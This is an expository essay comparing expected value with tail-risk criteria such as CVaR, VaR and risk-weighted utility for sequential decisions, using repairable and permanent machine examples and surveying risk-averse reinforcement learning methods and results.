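The encyclopedia draws on a theorem by Matthew Rabin to show another problem with putting all caution into the utilities. Suppose a person would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich she was. If she maximises expected utility, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, even a billion dollars. Few people who refuse the small bet would accept that consequence.

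### What it costs to drop the axiom

One way to defend expected utility is to describe the outcomes more fully. Someone who gets nothing from lottery C also regrets passing up a certain million, so that outcome may deserve a lower utility than getting nothing from A. But if outcomes can be divided without limit, the axioms no longer rule anything out. Richard Pettigrew found a systematic method that avoids this problem. In it, an outcome's utility depends on the gamble it belongs to. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, accepts that the method gives the right choices but objects that the new utilities don't correspond to anything a person recognisably wants.

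The machine example illustrates the objection. With r(q) = q², the method multiplies the utility of a broken machine by 1.9 and that of a working one by 0.9, so utilities of 0 and 10 become 0 and 9. Adding 10 to both original utilities should change nothing, but the method turns the resulting 10 and 20 into 19 and 18, which ranks the broken machine above the working one.

*Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (Briggs, 2020) raises a different objection. People whose preferences violate the subjective version of the independence axiom can end up with a strategy that is worse, whatever happens, than another they could have chosen. In the worn-bearing example, the owner judges plans by CVaR at p = 0.5 and must choose a setting that matters only if the bearing is worn. Without an inspection she chooses the bold setting, which scores 4. Someone then offers her a free inspection and 0.5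 in cash. She foresees that after bad news she would switch to the careful setting, so the offer scores only 3.5 today and she declines it. Yet accepting it and keeping the bold setting would have left her 0.5 better off in every case. Someone who maximises expected utility never has to give up money to avoid information, because she can always ignore it.

Buchak has two answers, depending on what a person is. If a person is a series of momentary selves, the better strategy was never available to the agent, because today's self can't choose for tomorrow's. The agent's loss then resembles that of two people who each act sensibly and together get a poor result. If a person is one agent over time, she can adopt a plan and keep to it, and she will accept the inspection. Buchak does grant some drawbacks, including that a risk-weighted agent can't be regarded as trying to estimate the value of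 its options accurately in the usual sense. For example, an agent with r(q) = q² values a bet that pays 100 on heads at 25, and values the same bet on tails at 25 too. Estimates of 50 for both have a smaller total squared error however the coin lands.

Williamson and Bottomley (2024), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, accept that expected utility is too strict but want to keep the part of independence called betweenness, which says that anyone indifferent between two options should also be indifferent to randomising between them. CVaR and Buchak's theory both violate it. Williamson and Bottomley propose weighted-linear utility, which multiplies each outcome's probability by a weight that depends on how good the outcome is, then takes the weighted average. If a breakdown has nine times the weight of a working bold machine, the bold start scores (0.9 · 1 · 10)/(0.1 · 9 + 0.9 · 1) = 5, the same as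 the careful start. A coin toss between the two then also scores 5, whatever the weight of careful running. Weighted-linear utility can therefore give extra weight to bad outcomes without making someone who is indifferent between two options averse to tossing a coin between them.

For the owner of a permanent machine, the coin toss is a weak objection in practice, because nobody forces her to toss the coin. The refused inspection is a more serious objection, because operators receive new information all the time, and a safety criterion that gives them a reason to avoid it is dangerous. Keeping to the original plan removes that reason, but it also brings the oddities of precommitted CVaR.

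Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that if people judge whole courses of action, as many theorists think they should, risk-weighted utility recommends approximately what expected utility does. Many small independent risks average out, as they did for the company with a thousand machines. But a single irreversible decision with a large stake has no other risks to average out with, and safety questions tend to arise in decisions of this kind.

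### What expected value pays for an open option

Economists have known since the 1970s that expected value can account for irreversibility if the model includes learning, even though it may seem only to add up outcomes, whether or not they can be undone. OECD's *Quasi-option value* credits the idea to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*.

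Suppose a government can develop a valley now or wait. Developing now pays 2 in the first period, and waiting pays 1. In the second period, a developed valley is worth either 10 or −8, with equal probability, and an undeveloped one is worth 0. Nobody can restore the valley after development.

| Plan | First period | Second period, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 2 | 1 | 3 |
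| Never develop | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wait, then decide without news | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wait, learn the value, then decide | 1 | 5 | 6 |

A simple cost-benefit study compares the first two rows and recommends development. A government that expects to learn the value should wait, because it will then develop only in the good case and avoid the −8. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) defines the quasi-option value as the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it, which here is 6 − 2 = 4. Investment theorists following Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck instead compare the best plan that allows waiting with the best plan that must be fixed today, and get 6 − 3 = 3. The OECD chapter uses the older name, quasi-option value, for a quantity that also comes to 3. Waiting is the better choice under all three definitions, and none assumes risk aversion.

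The same reasoning applies to the permanent machine when one in ten is a dud. Suppose a test takes a day without pay and reveals which kind the owner has. Without the test, her best choice is to start boldly, for a mean of 9 a day. With it, she starts boldly on a sound machine and carefully on a dud, for a mean of 9.5. The test is worthwhile if her discount factor is above about 0.95. If breakdowns are pure chance, the test reveals nothing, so maximizing expected value gives her no reason to accept the delay.

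On this view, the value of being able to reverse a decision depends on what one might learn and what it would change. If the valley were worth 10 or 1, the government would develop it either way, and learning would be worth nothing. A large enough immediate gain can also outweigh the value of reversibility. If development now yielded 6 in the first period instead of 2, the government should go ahead and accept an even chance of being stuck with −8. Someone who thinks permanence is bad in itself will object, and the defender of expected utility will ask them to count that badness as a lower utility.

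It is less clear how much option value matters in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than correctly estimating ordinary values such as the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a small survey about water quality in an Iowa lake, by contrast, the value people placed on deciding a year later, with more information, was over 75 percent of what they would pay for the improvement. Delay can also have irreversible effects. Postponing action on climate change avoids spending that may prove unnecessary, but warming continues in the meantime.

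### A bet that grows on average and shrinks in practice

Suppose a gambler starts with 100 and stakes everything on a fair coin in every round. Heads adds 50 percent and tails takes away 40 percent. Her mean wealth grows by 5 percent a round, to about 13,150 after 100 rounds. But one head and one tail multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the typical path shrinks by about 5 percent a round. The median gambler ends with about 0.52, and only about 14 percent end with more than they started with. The mean is high because a few gamblers end with enormous fortunes.

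The physicist Ole Peters concludes that the expected value answers the wrong question. It averages over many gamblers who play side by side, while a single gambler plays one round after another and can't collect from the others. Peters argues that she should maximise the rate at which her own wealth grows over time. For this bet, the rate is

½ · log 1.5 + ½ · log 0.6 ≈ −0.053 per round,

so she should refuse, and no attitude to risk enters into the argument.

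Defenders of expected utility reply that the bet is an objection only to maximizing expected *money*. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in the eighteenth century that the utility of wealth grows like its logarithm, and the expected gain in log wealth is exactly the rate above. If the gambler can choose her stake, the best stake under both approaches is a quarter of her wealth each round, which makes the typical path grow by about 0.6 percent a round, to about 186 after 100 rounds.

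Peters's rule and logarithmic utility can disagree when the stakes stay fixed. If heads always adds 50 units and tails always removes 40, Peters's rule accepts the bet because it gains 5 units a round on average. Someone with logarithmic utility accepts a single such bet only if she has more than 200 units. The economist Paul Samuelson also objected to the claim that everyone with a long horizon should maximise the growth rate, since expected utility theory allows other utility functions. When the stakes are proportional to wealth, a large group that pools its wealth after every round can grow it at nearly 5 percent a round, so its members have good reason to play.

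The bet is therefore a strong argument against maximising expected money when losses compound, but only a weak one against maximising expected utility. However, logarithmic utility assigns minus infinity to losing everything. If a breakdown left the owner with nothing, she would refuse a bold start even if the chance of breakdown were one in a trillion. Every policy with some chance of ruin would also score minus infinity, so the theory couldn't rank these policies against each other. An infinite loss also violates the continuity axiom, on which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem depends. To use the theory for real decisions, she has to give ruin a finite utility.

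### Utilities, priors and computation

Finding that number is hard when nobody has experienced the outcome. Suppose a broken machine leaks, and the owner values every unit equally. With a breakdown probability of 0.1, she should start carefully if the leak loses more than 40 units a day, which she can probably judge. With a probability of one in a million, the threshold is about 5 million units a day, and she has little experience to help her judge whether a leak would exceed it.

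CVaR has the same problem because it also averages the sizes of losses. At p = 0.05 it lowers the threshold to about 250,000, but she still has to compare the leak with that figure. Neither a quantile nor Moldovan and Abbeel's minimum probability of return depends on the sizes of losses, though someone still has to specify which states count as home. The recovery theories based on long-run reward depend on the reward values just as expected value does.

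Utilities without an upper limit cause a further problem. In the St Petersburg game, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and a first head on toss n pays 2ⁿ. The mean is infinite because each possible length adds 1 to it. CVaR remains finite at any level p below 1, because it leaves out the largest prizes; at p = 0.5 it is 2. In the Pasadena game, the payments are 2ⁿ/n and alternate between gains and losses. The mean doesn't exist, because adding the terms in different orders gives different totals, and CVaR also fails, because the average loss in the tail is infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that adding a dollar to every payment improves the game, yet ordinary expected utility can't rank the improved game higher. Suggested repairs include limiting utilities and comparing two options state by state before averaging.

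The dependence on a prior is harder to fix with a rule. Leike and colleagues recall that a Bayesian agent may not explore enough to lose the bias of its prior, and the machine example illustrates this. An operator is running a repairable machine carefully for 5 a day, which is worth 500 in total at a discount factor of 0.99. Going back to try a bold start is worth about 988 if it is safe. But if the operator thinks the chance that going back permanently destroys the machine is above about 49 percent, carrying on has the higher expected value. Careful running gives no evidence about what going back would do, so the operator's belief never changes, and the operator keeps earning half of what the machine could produce even if going back was safe all along.

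The defender can reply that staying put is correct given this belief, and that exploring would be fatal on a machine where the belief is true. This is a fair answer, but it makes safety depend entirely on the prior. A tail criterion that averages over unknown environments also needs a prior, though CVaR depends on it a little less because it gives more weight to bad possibilities. Ryabko and Hutter's learner works with any positive weights, but its list must still include the true environment, and its guarantee would not cover the case where going back destroys the machine.

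One can also replace the single prior with a set of priors. The encyclopedia compares the set to a committee whose members each have their own probabilities. Under a rule from Isaac Levi, an option is permissible if it is best according to at least one member. If the committee's estimates of the breakdown probability range from 0.05 to 0.6, the bold start has a mean between 4 and 9.5 a day, and both starts are permissible. A more cautious rule picks the option with the best worst-case mean, which is the careful start. CVaR is a version of this cautious rule in which the level p determines how far the members' probabilities may differ.

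Expected value is easier to compute when the odds are known, because dynamic programming works without the running target that static CVaR needs. Buchak acknowledges a similar difficulty for risk-weighted utility, where the value of part of a plan can depend on the rest. The advantage shrinks when the environment is unknown, because the agent must then plan for everything it might learn. With two actions and two possible results a day, there are about 10¹⁸ histories over 30 days, so any practical agent has to approximate. Moldovan and Abbeel had to approximate too, but their test is conservative. An approximation to expected value is not conservative by design, and it can miss a rare disaster because none of its sampled futures contains one.

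## When the two criteria agree and when they part

In a finite communicating MDP with known probabilities, the best achievable mean, VaR and CVaR of the long-run average reward are provably equal. An operator who cares about that average and can always get back to the best long-run reward therefore has little reason to worry about the worst twentieth of runs. The criteria can still disagree when the horizon is short, when the operator applies CVaR afresh at every step, or when some losses are or may be permanent.

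### Where a run ends up

The proof relies on *end components*. An end component is a set of states, together with some of the actions available there, such that these actions never lead out of the set and the agent can use them to reach any state in the set from any other. The agent can therefore stay in the set forever and keep moving among its states. An end component is *maximal* if no larger one contains it.

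The permanent machine has three maximal end components, each with a single state: running carefully, running boldly and broken. The start state belongs to none of them because every action leaves it for good. On the repairable machine, all four states and all their actions form one maximal end component. It contains smaller end components, such as the broken state with waiting as the only action.

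Křetínský and Meggendorfer use the known result that, under any policy, a run in a finite MDP eventually stays in one maximal end component with probability 1. Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes*, express this in terms of recurrence, saying that the states and actions that occur infinitely often in a run form an end component. If a run keeps using an action that has a 1 percent chance of leading to some state, it will reach that state again and again. The recurring set therefore has no exits, and its states are connected because the run keeps moving between them.

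Each maximal end component has a best long-run average reward v. *Percentile Objective Criteria in Limiting Average Markov Control Problems* (Filar, Krass and Ross, 1989) divides the states in the same way, into "strongly communicating classes". If a run settles in one of these classes, its long-run average is at most v with probability 1 under any policy. Some policy that depends only on the current state achieves exactly v there with probability 1. Good and bad luck average out because the agent faces the same chances repeatedly.

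Any policy settles in each component with some probability. Křetínský and Meggendorfer construct a second policy that settles in each component with the same probability and then switches to the best behaviour for that component. The second policy's long-run average is at least as likely to exceed any given threshold. Mean, VaR and CVaR never fall when a distribution improves in this way, so the second policy is at least as good by all three. The only remaining choice that affects the tail of the best long-run average is how likely the run is to settle in each component.

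This makes CVaR easier to optimise for a long-run average than for a total. Past earnings do not affect the long-run average, so the operator needs no running target. A policy that depends only on the current state can maximise CVaR, and Křetínský and Meggendorfer find one in polynomial time by linear programming.

An operator who sets a minimum for both the mean and the CVaR needs memory. On the permanent machine, a single random choice on the first morning can meet both minimums. But if an operator who is running carefully can still switch to a bold start on any later day, repeating the random choice every morning will almost certainly lead to a bold start eventually, which lowers the CVaR at p = 0.05 to 0. So the operator has to choose at random once and remember the result.

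### The agreement result

In a communicating MDP, the whole state space is one end component with a single best average v. Every policy has a long-run average of at most v with probability 1, so its mean, VaR and CVaR can't exceed v. The best policy averages exactly v with probability 1, and a return that is certain has the same mean, VaR and CVaR at every level p between 0 and 1. The best value is therefore v by all three measures, and for the repairable machine v is 10.

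Filar and colleagues prove a matching result for percentiles. They study the highest probability with which any policy can make the long-run average reach a given target. In a communicating MDP, this probability is 1 for every target up to v and 0 for every target above it. In an MDP with several components, it falls in steps as the target rises.

| Target for the long-run average | Best probability, permanent machine | Best probability, repairable machine |
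|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Above 5, up to 10 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Above 10 | 0 | 0 |

Filar and colleagues calculate these probabilities by replacing the rewards with 1 in every component whose best average meets the target and 0 everywhere else, then maximising the expected average. An operator with a fixed target can therefore find the safest policy with the standard methods for expected value.

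The two criteria agree on the best value but can still rank other policies differently, because the option to repair removes the disagreement only if the operator uses it. Suppose an operator starts the repairable machine boldly once and, if it breaks, waits forever instead of repairing it. The long-run average then has the same distribution as after a bold start on the permanent machine, with a higher mean than careful running but a lower CVaR at p = 0.05.

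This lazy policy also has a VaR of 10 at p = 0.2, so it is optimal by VaR even though a tenth of the operators who follow it earn nothing. This can't happen under the mean or CVaR. No run can average more than v, so a policy whose mean is v, or whose worst fraction p of runs averages v, must yield v with probability 1.

Time inconsistency also disappears in a communicating MDP. After any finite history, the best long-run value is still v at every level p, and the same policy still attains it. Unlike the owner with the worn bearing, an operator who reapplies CVaR every morning never has a reason to drop the plan.

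Permanence alone doesn't make the criteria disagree. If bold starts on the permanent machine always succeeded, a careful start would still be a trap, but mean, VaR and CVaR would all favour the bold start because it would return 10 every time. The criteria's best values can differ only when no policy is certain to reach the best component. Ryabko and Hutter's definition of an explorable environment includes this certainty, so the best policy there has no bad tail in the long run, whether or not the environment is recoverable. Recoverability helps an agent that has already made mistakes, which matters most to a learner.

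The choice between an average and a guarantee also arises when the operator must limit a cost. Ross and Varadarajan (1989), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, compare a limit on the expected average cost with a limit that the average cost must meet with probability 1. They note that the best policies under the two limits differ in many nontrivial problems. Suppose bold running emits one unit of smoke a day, careful running emits none, and a permit allows an average of half a unit. An operator who tosses a coin once to decide whether to run the repairable machine boldly or carefully for ever meets the limit in expectation, but has a 50% chance of exceeding it for ever. Alternating between bold and careful spells that slowly get longer meets the limit in every run, and also earns 7.5 a day on average.

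### When the horizon is short

The operator of a repairable machine may need results within days. Over different time spans, the table compares careful running with the bold policy, which loses two days' pay with each failed start.

| Days | Careful: total | Bold: mean | Bold: VaR at 0.05 | Bold: CVaR at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 27.9 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | 20 | 37.8 | 20 | 16 |
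| 5 | 25 | 47.8 | 30 | 25.8 |
| 30 | 150 | 297.8 | 280 | 275.6 |

The bold policy has the better mean over any number of days. Careful running has the better CVaR at p = 0.05 over four days or fewer, and the bold policy has the better CVaR over five or more. The worst twentieth of bold runs all begin with a failure. Over four days, four fifths of these runs succeed at the second attempt and earn 20, and the other fifth fail again and earn nothing, so their average is 16.

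Over longer spans, the runs in the tail average about 1.2 failures and lose about 24.4 units of pay in total. This loss hardly changes with the length of the span, so the CVaR is about 9.2 a day over 30 days and 9.9 a day over a year, and it approaches 10 as the span grows.

A stricter level delays the change but doesn't prevent it. At p = 0.01 the bold policy is better from nine days on, at p = 0.001 from 13 days, and at one in a million from 25 days. Each tenfold cut in p adds one more failure to the runs in the tail. That failure loses 20 units, and an operator who earns 10 a day instead of 5 makes up the loss with four days of extra earnings.

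Discounting has a similar effect. The bold policy has the higher mean discounted return at every discount factor, but its CVaR at p = 0.05 is higher only when the factor is above about 0.74. At 0.9 its CVaR is about 78, compared with 50 for careful running.

Convergence is slower when the risk never ends. *Long-Term Sequential Decision Making Under Risk* (Mirzanejad, Bourdache and Mouaddib, 2026) compares two plans. An agent that pays for protection and acts cautiously gets 20 with probability 0.99 and −110 with probability 0.01. An agent that acts aggressively without protection gets 40 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1. The aggressive plan has the higher mean (26 against 18.7) but the lower CVaR at p = 0.1 (−100 against 7).

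If the agent can repeat the same plan in independent rounds and carry its losses forward, the CVaR of the total favours the aggressive plan after about 50 rounds. With the repairable machine, this takes only days because the risk ends with the first successful start. Here every round brings a new chance of disaster, so the per-round gap between the mean and the CVaR shrinks only like one over the square root of the number of rounds. If a loss of 100 would bankrupt the agent, it can't count on 50 rounds, and the problem becomes one of permanent loss.

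### When every start gets a new penalty

An operator who applies nested CVaR at p = 0.05 never starts the repairable machine boldly, however long the horizon. Under the static criterion, the adversary who reweights the probabilities can make the first start fail for certain, but then has only a factor of two left for the rest of the run. Under the nested criterion, the adversary gets a new factor of 20 at every start, and so can make every start fail.

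A bold start then looks like two wasted days followed by the same choice, so the operator settles for 5 a day. Yet the bold policy earns a long-run average of 10 a day with probability 1. The operator gives up half the income forever to avoid an endless series of failures, which has probability zero.

According to *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the values of nested measures are hard to interpret because they can depend on the order in which rewards accrue. As before, the division into steps also matters. If the operator treats "keep trying until the machine runs" as one step, the criterion counts that step as a loss of about 24.4 units, as static CVaR does, and the bold policy is better over any long span.

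Whether a bold start can be better depends on the level p. At p = 0.11, nested CVaR raises the failure probability from 0.1 to about 0.91, which leaves success possible, and a bold start is better whenever more than 20 days remain. At p = 0.1 or below, the failure probability in the calculation becomes 1, so no horizon is long enough to make a bold start better. The adversary has in effect removed the only route to bold running, so the machine in the calculation is no longer communicating.

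### When the machine may not be repairable

The criteria can agree even when the environment is uncertain. In a countable value-stable class, no policy can achieve a higher average reward in any environment than Ryabko and Hutter's learner, so the learner's distribution of average reward stochastically dominates every other policy's under any prior on the class. It therefore has the best mean, and the best VaR and CVaR at every level.

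A bad tail may remain, as when one repairable machine in ten is a dud. But no policy can improve that tail, so the operator gains nothing by using a tail criterion to choose a policy. This case best supports the view that recoverability makes tail criteria unnecessary, and it requires every environment on the list to be forgiving.

Suppose instead that the operator gives a probability of 0.1 to the machine being the permanent one. A bold start breaks the machine with probability 0.1 in either case, so 1 percent of runs end with a broken machine that nobody can repair. The other 99 percent eventually earn 10 a day. The long-run mean is 9.9, and for p of at least 0.01 the long-run CVaR is

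10 · (1 − 0.01/p).

The other start has a CVaR of 8 at p = 0.05, 5 at p = 0.02 and 0 at p = 0.01. The careful start always yields 5, so it is better by CVaR when p is below 0.02. More time does not change this, because the worst 1 percent of cases never recover.

More generally, if the operator gives the permanent machine a probability b, the careful start is better when p is below 0.2b. When b = 1, the threshold is 0.2, as for the permanent machine. An operator who has settled on p = 0.05 needs at least 75 percent confidence in repair to justify a bold start.

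In a third plan, the operator starts carefully and tries to go back the next morning, which works only on the repairable machine. If it works, the operator starts boldly and retries after any failure. If not, the machine keeps running carefully. The long-run average is 10 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. This plan is never worse in the long run than always running carefully, and its mean is 9.5 rather than 5. Yet both plans have a CVaR of 5 at p = 0.01, because the improvement falls outside the worst 1% of outcomes. An operator who uses a level this strict should at least break ties by the mean.

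The probability of 0.1 for the permanent machine may be a poor estimate. Delage and Mannor (2010) observe that a strategy often performs very differently than its designer expected because the designer had to estimate the model's parameters, and they propose percentile criteria for this problem. The result depends on which quantity the percentile is taken over. If the operator scores each possible machine by its mean, a bold start is worth 10 on the repairable machine and 9 on the permanent one, so it is better than a careful start at every percentile. This comparison misses the 1 percent of runs that end in permanent failure, because each machine's outcomes are averaged before the percentile is taken.

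### When each day counts separately

The agreement result concerns the average over a whole run, but much of the average-reward literature applies CVaR to single days. Rojas and Lee (2024), in *Burning RED*, call this the "natural interpretation" of CVaR in that setting. Their algorithm learns the policy and the edge of the tail together from one error signal, so it doesn't need an enlarged state or a separate search over possible edges. But it maximises the long-run CVaR of a single day's reward, which can differ from the mean even in a very forgiving environment.

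Suppose the owner of the machine that fails on a random tenth of days, and is ready again the next morning, can also run it carefully and earn a steady 5 a day. The bold policy of running it normally has a long-run average of 9 with probability 1, so it beats the careful policy on the mean, VaR and CVaR of that average. But its single-day CVaR at p = 0.05 is 0, while the careful policy's is 5. For 30-day totals, the bold policy's CVaR is about 7.8 a day, so it is again the better policy.

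Which of these figures matters again depends on the owner's savings. This hardly matters for the original repairable machine, because every day after the first success pays 10.

The causes of disagreement are easiest to compare by the level p below which a careful start is better. The bold policy has the higher expected value in every row.

| Machine | What the operator applies CVaR to | Careful start is better when | Cause of disagreement |
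|---|---|---|---|
| Repairable | Long-run average | Never | None |
| Repairable | Total over 4 days | p is below 0.11 | Short horizon |
| Repairable | Total over 30 days | p is below about 2 in 100 million | Short horizon |
| Repairable | Every step in turn (nested) | p is 0.1 or less, for any horizon | Nesting |
| Permanent | Long-run average | p is below 0.2 | Permanence |
| Permanent with probability 0.1, otherwise repairable | Long-run average | p is below 0.02 | Ignorance about permanence |
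| Fails on scattered days | A single day's reward | p is below 0.2 | Judging days separately |

So recoverability makes tail criteria unnecessary for an operator who knows that the machine is repairable, can wait a few weeks and cares about the total. When the damage may be permanent, waiting doesn't help, and the operator still has to decide how much weight to give the runs that never recover.

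## What can be measured: the size of the tail or the possibility of return

An operator deciding how much weight to give the runs that never recover first needs to know how common they are. So far these figures have come from the factory or from a model, but in practice someone usually has to estimate them from a limited number of runs. A tail criterion needs examples of bad outcomes, and a recovery criterion needs examples of an agent recovering from a mistake. An agent with a good policy rarely gets into trouble, so its runs provide few examples of either.

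### Ten runs out of a thousand

At p = 0.01, a CVaR estimate from 1,000 test runs is the average of only the ten worst. The other 990 help locate where the tail begins but provide no information about how bad the outcomes in the tail are.

Suppose the improved machine, which breaks on one bold start in a thousand, leaks at a cost of 1,000 a day once broken. The true CVaR of a bold start at p = 0.01 is then −91 a day, far below the 5 a day from a careful start. An owner who doesn't know the odds might estimate the CVaR by watching 1,000 bold starts on other machines and averaging the worst ten.

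| Breakdowns in 1,000 starts | Probability | Estimated CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 10 |
| 1 | 37% | −91 |
| 2 | 18% | −192 |
| 3 or more | 8% | −293 or lower |

The bold start looks perfectly safe in 37 percent of such tests. The usual error bars don't reveal the risk, because ten identical returns of 10 have no spread. The chance of missing the leak doesn't depend on its size, so it would still be 37 percent if the leak lost a million a day.

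A test without failures limits how likely a failure can be. If more than 0.3 percent of starts failed, 1,000 starts in a row would all succeed less than 5 percent of the time. After n starts without a failure, the upper limit on the probability of failure is about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. A cautious owner can use this limit instead of the estimated probability, which lowers the CVaR from 10 to −293 and leads her to start carefully. But this calculation requires the cost of the leak, which she can't learn from successful starts.

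### Learners that discard most of their runs

Learning a policy is harder than testing one because the policy keeps changing, so earlier runs become a poor guide to it. In a common approach, the *policy gradient*, the learner makes a batch of runs with some randomness in its choices, then shifts its policy towards the actions that preceded better returns. The standard version for CVaR keeps only the worst fraction p of each batch. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Return Capping* that this discards 95 percent of the runs at p = 0.05. Luo and Delage (2026) use batches of 20 runs in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, so only two runs per batch fall in the tail at p = 0.1.

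Because the learner ignores its best runs, it can't learn from a good choice that took a run out of the tail. It can also stop learning altogether, because the standard update weights each run in the tail by how far its return falls below the tail's edge. If two machines break in a batch of 20 bold starts, the two worst runs both return 0. At p = 0.1 the edge of the tail is also 0, so both runs get a weight of zero and the policy doesn't change, even though the batch contains the outcome the learner should avoid.

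Mead and colleagues keep all the runs but count any return above a cap C as C. They prove that if C equals the VaR of the best CVaR policy, maximising the expected capped return also maximises CVaR. This is Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula with the threshold fixed at that VaR.

The cap has to be about right. On the permanent machine at p = 0.05, the careful start is best and the correct cap is 5. With that cap, the careful start earns 5 and the bold start earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. With a cap of 6, the bold start earns 5.4, so the learner wrongly chooses it. The correct cap isn't known in advance, so the learner adjusts its cap after every batch towards the VaR of its current policy, without letting it fall below a fixed minimum.

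One test is a betting game with 16 tokens, six rounds and an 80 percent chance of winning each bet. Betting everything in every round gives the highest mean, about 268 tokens, but 74 percent of players end with nothing. At p = 0.2, the standard CVaR method learned never to bet, which is safe but far from the best CVaR, while return capping found a better policy.

In another test, the short route through a maze passes a guard post. The guard is there a fifth of the time and imposes a penalty averaging 32, twice the reward for reaching the goal. Return capping learned the longer, safe route in all six training runs. The standard method never learned to reach the goal, and a stronger baseline that Mead and colleagues built found the safe route in two of six runs. On a road-navigation task, this baseline did about as well as return capping, except that two of its eight training runs never learned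 to reach the destination. Mead and colleagues omit those two runs from their main graph and show them in an appendix.

In the mazes, the lowest cap that is correct in theory worked worse than even lower ones. Mead and colleagues suggest that a high cap draws the learner to the short route before it has discovered the long one. In a simulated moon landing, they got reliable results only by first training a policy that ignored risk, which took another 400,000 steps.

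Since CVaR is an average of quantiles, Luo and Delage instead add a quantile signal to the standard CVaR update. Because VaR can be decomposed step by step, every step of every run, good or bad, can improve the quantile estimate. In a similar maze, their learner quickly settled on the safe route in ten training runs, while return capping earned high returns but did not always take the safe route.

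This comparison doesn't settle which method is better. Luo and Delage appear to have run return capping with the theoretically correct cap, which Mead and colleagues had already found to work poorly in mazes. Luo and Delage also haven't proved that their own quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting policy.

Neither paper counts disasters. In the mazes this hardly matters, because an agent on the safe route never meets the guard. It matters more for the moon landing, where the added risk is a random bonus or penalty for landing on the right. A lander that learns to prefer the left has a better CVaR but may crash just as often.

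### Extrapolating from bad to worse

All these methods need some bad runs in the sample. *Extreme value theory* tries to estimate losses beyond those in the sample from the shape of the tail. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, apply it to neural-network policies. They choose a high but not extreme loss u and fit a standard curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the amounts by which losses exceed u. If a share q of runs exceeds u, by m on average, the estimated CVaR loss is

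u + m · [ 1 + ((q/p)^ξ − 1)/ξ ],

where the shape ξ measures how heavy the tail is. As ξ approaches zero, the expression in brackets becomes 1 + log(q/p).

If 1 percent of losses exceed 20, by 5 on average, the CVaR loss at p = 0.001 is 36.5 when the shape parameter ξ is near zero and 43.9 when ξ = 0.4. With 10,000 runs, the direct estimate would average the ten largest losses, while the fitted curve uses the hundred or so above 20. But the fitted estimate depends on ξ, which the method has to estimate from those same hundred losses.

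Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained policies to hedge a stock option by trading the stock to offset what the option's seller may have to pay. The stock starts at 100, and the option lets its holder buy it at 140 three months later. The price jumps about once every ten years on average, typically by half. They trained one policy on the fitted estimate and one on the direct estimate, both at p = 0.001.

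| Loss | Direct estimate | Extreme value theory |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 ordinary paths: mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| 100,000 ordinary paths: largest | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| 3,000 extreme paths: mean | 17.5 | 10.0 |
| 3,000 extreme paths: largest | 114 | 84 |

The extreme paths are those on which the unhedged option would have paid out more than on 99.9 percent of paths. The policy that used the fitted curve had considerably smaller losses on these paths, and it kept this advantage when Pérez Mendoza and Godin cut the training set from 400,000 paths to 50,000. The table also shows that even a large test can miss the worst losses. For the policy trained on the direct estimate, the largest loss on 100,000 ordinary paths was less than half the largest on the 3,000 extreme ones.

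Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that the improvement on extreme paths doesn't imply an equal reduction in overall risk. They chose these paths by the option's payout rather than each policy's own losses, so a policy can do better on them and still have much the same CVaR. In a separate comparison, the two training methods reached similar CVaR scores after about 20 of 50 rounds of training. The evidence therefore supports the claim that losses are smaller in one kind of disaster, a large rise in the price.

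The method also assumes that the worst losses continue the pattern of the moderately bad ones. This is plausible for prices but not for machine breakdowns. Every bold start returns exactly 10 until the first machine breaks, so the earlier data contain no pattern of losses to extrapolate. Even when there is such a pattern, the fitting procedure always estimates a shape parameter below one half, so it underestimates how heavy the tail is when the variance is infinite.

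### Counting disasters

*Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) accounts for disasters by adapting Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that tries out many sequences of actions in a simulator before choosing one. Ordinary versions record only the average result of each action. Trinh and colleagues record the full distribution of results and prefer actions with a high CVaR, while still trying less explored ones. Their first planner, CATSO, stores each distribution on a grid, and their second, PATSO, stores it as a list of sampled values.

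After planning, they made 200 test runs and counted the disasters. The table gives averages over 50 repetitions.

| Task | Disaster | Planners that use averages | CATSO | PATSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting game | Bankruptcy | 21–23 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| Guarded maze | Severe penalty from the guard | 60–62 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Shortcut along a cliff | Fall | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Road network | Largest cost on a risky road | 2.8–3.4 | 3.4 | 0 |
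| Treasure hunt | Loss of 10 | 120 | 0 | 0 |

Disasters fell sharply in most cases, so the improvement extends beyond the CVaR score. But the two measures don't always improve together. On the road network, CATSO estimated its nested CVaR target much more accurately than PATSO did, with an error of 1.4 against 5.1, but it had as many disasters as the ordinary planners, while PATSO had none. In the betting game, PATSO had the smaller error but four times as many bankruptcies as CATSO. Both planners also had a negative static CVaR in that game, while a player who never bets scores zero.

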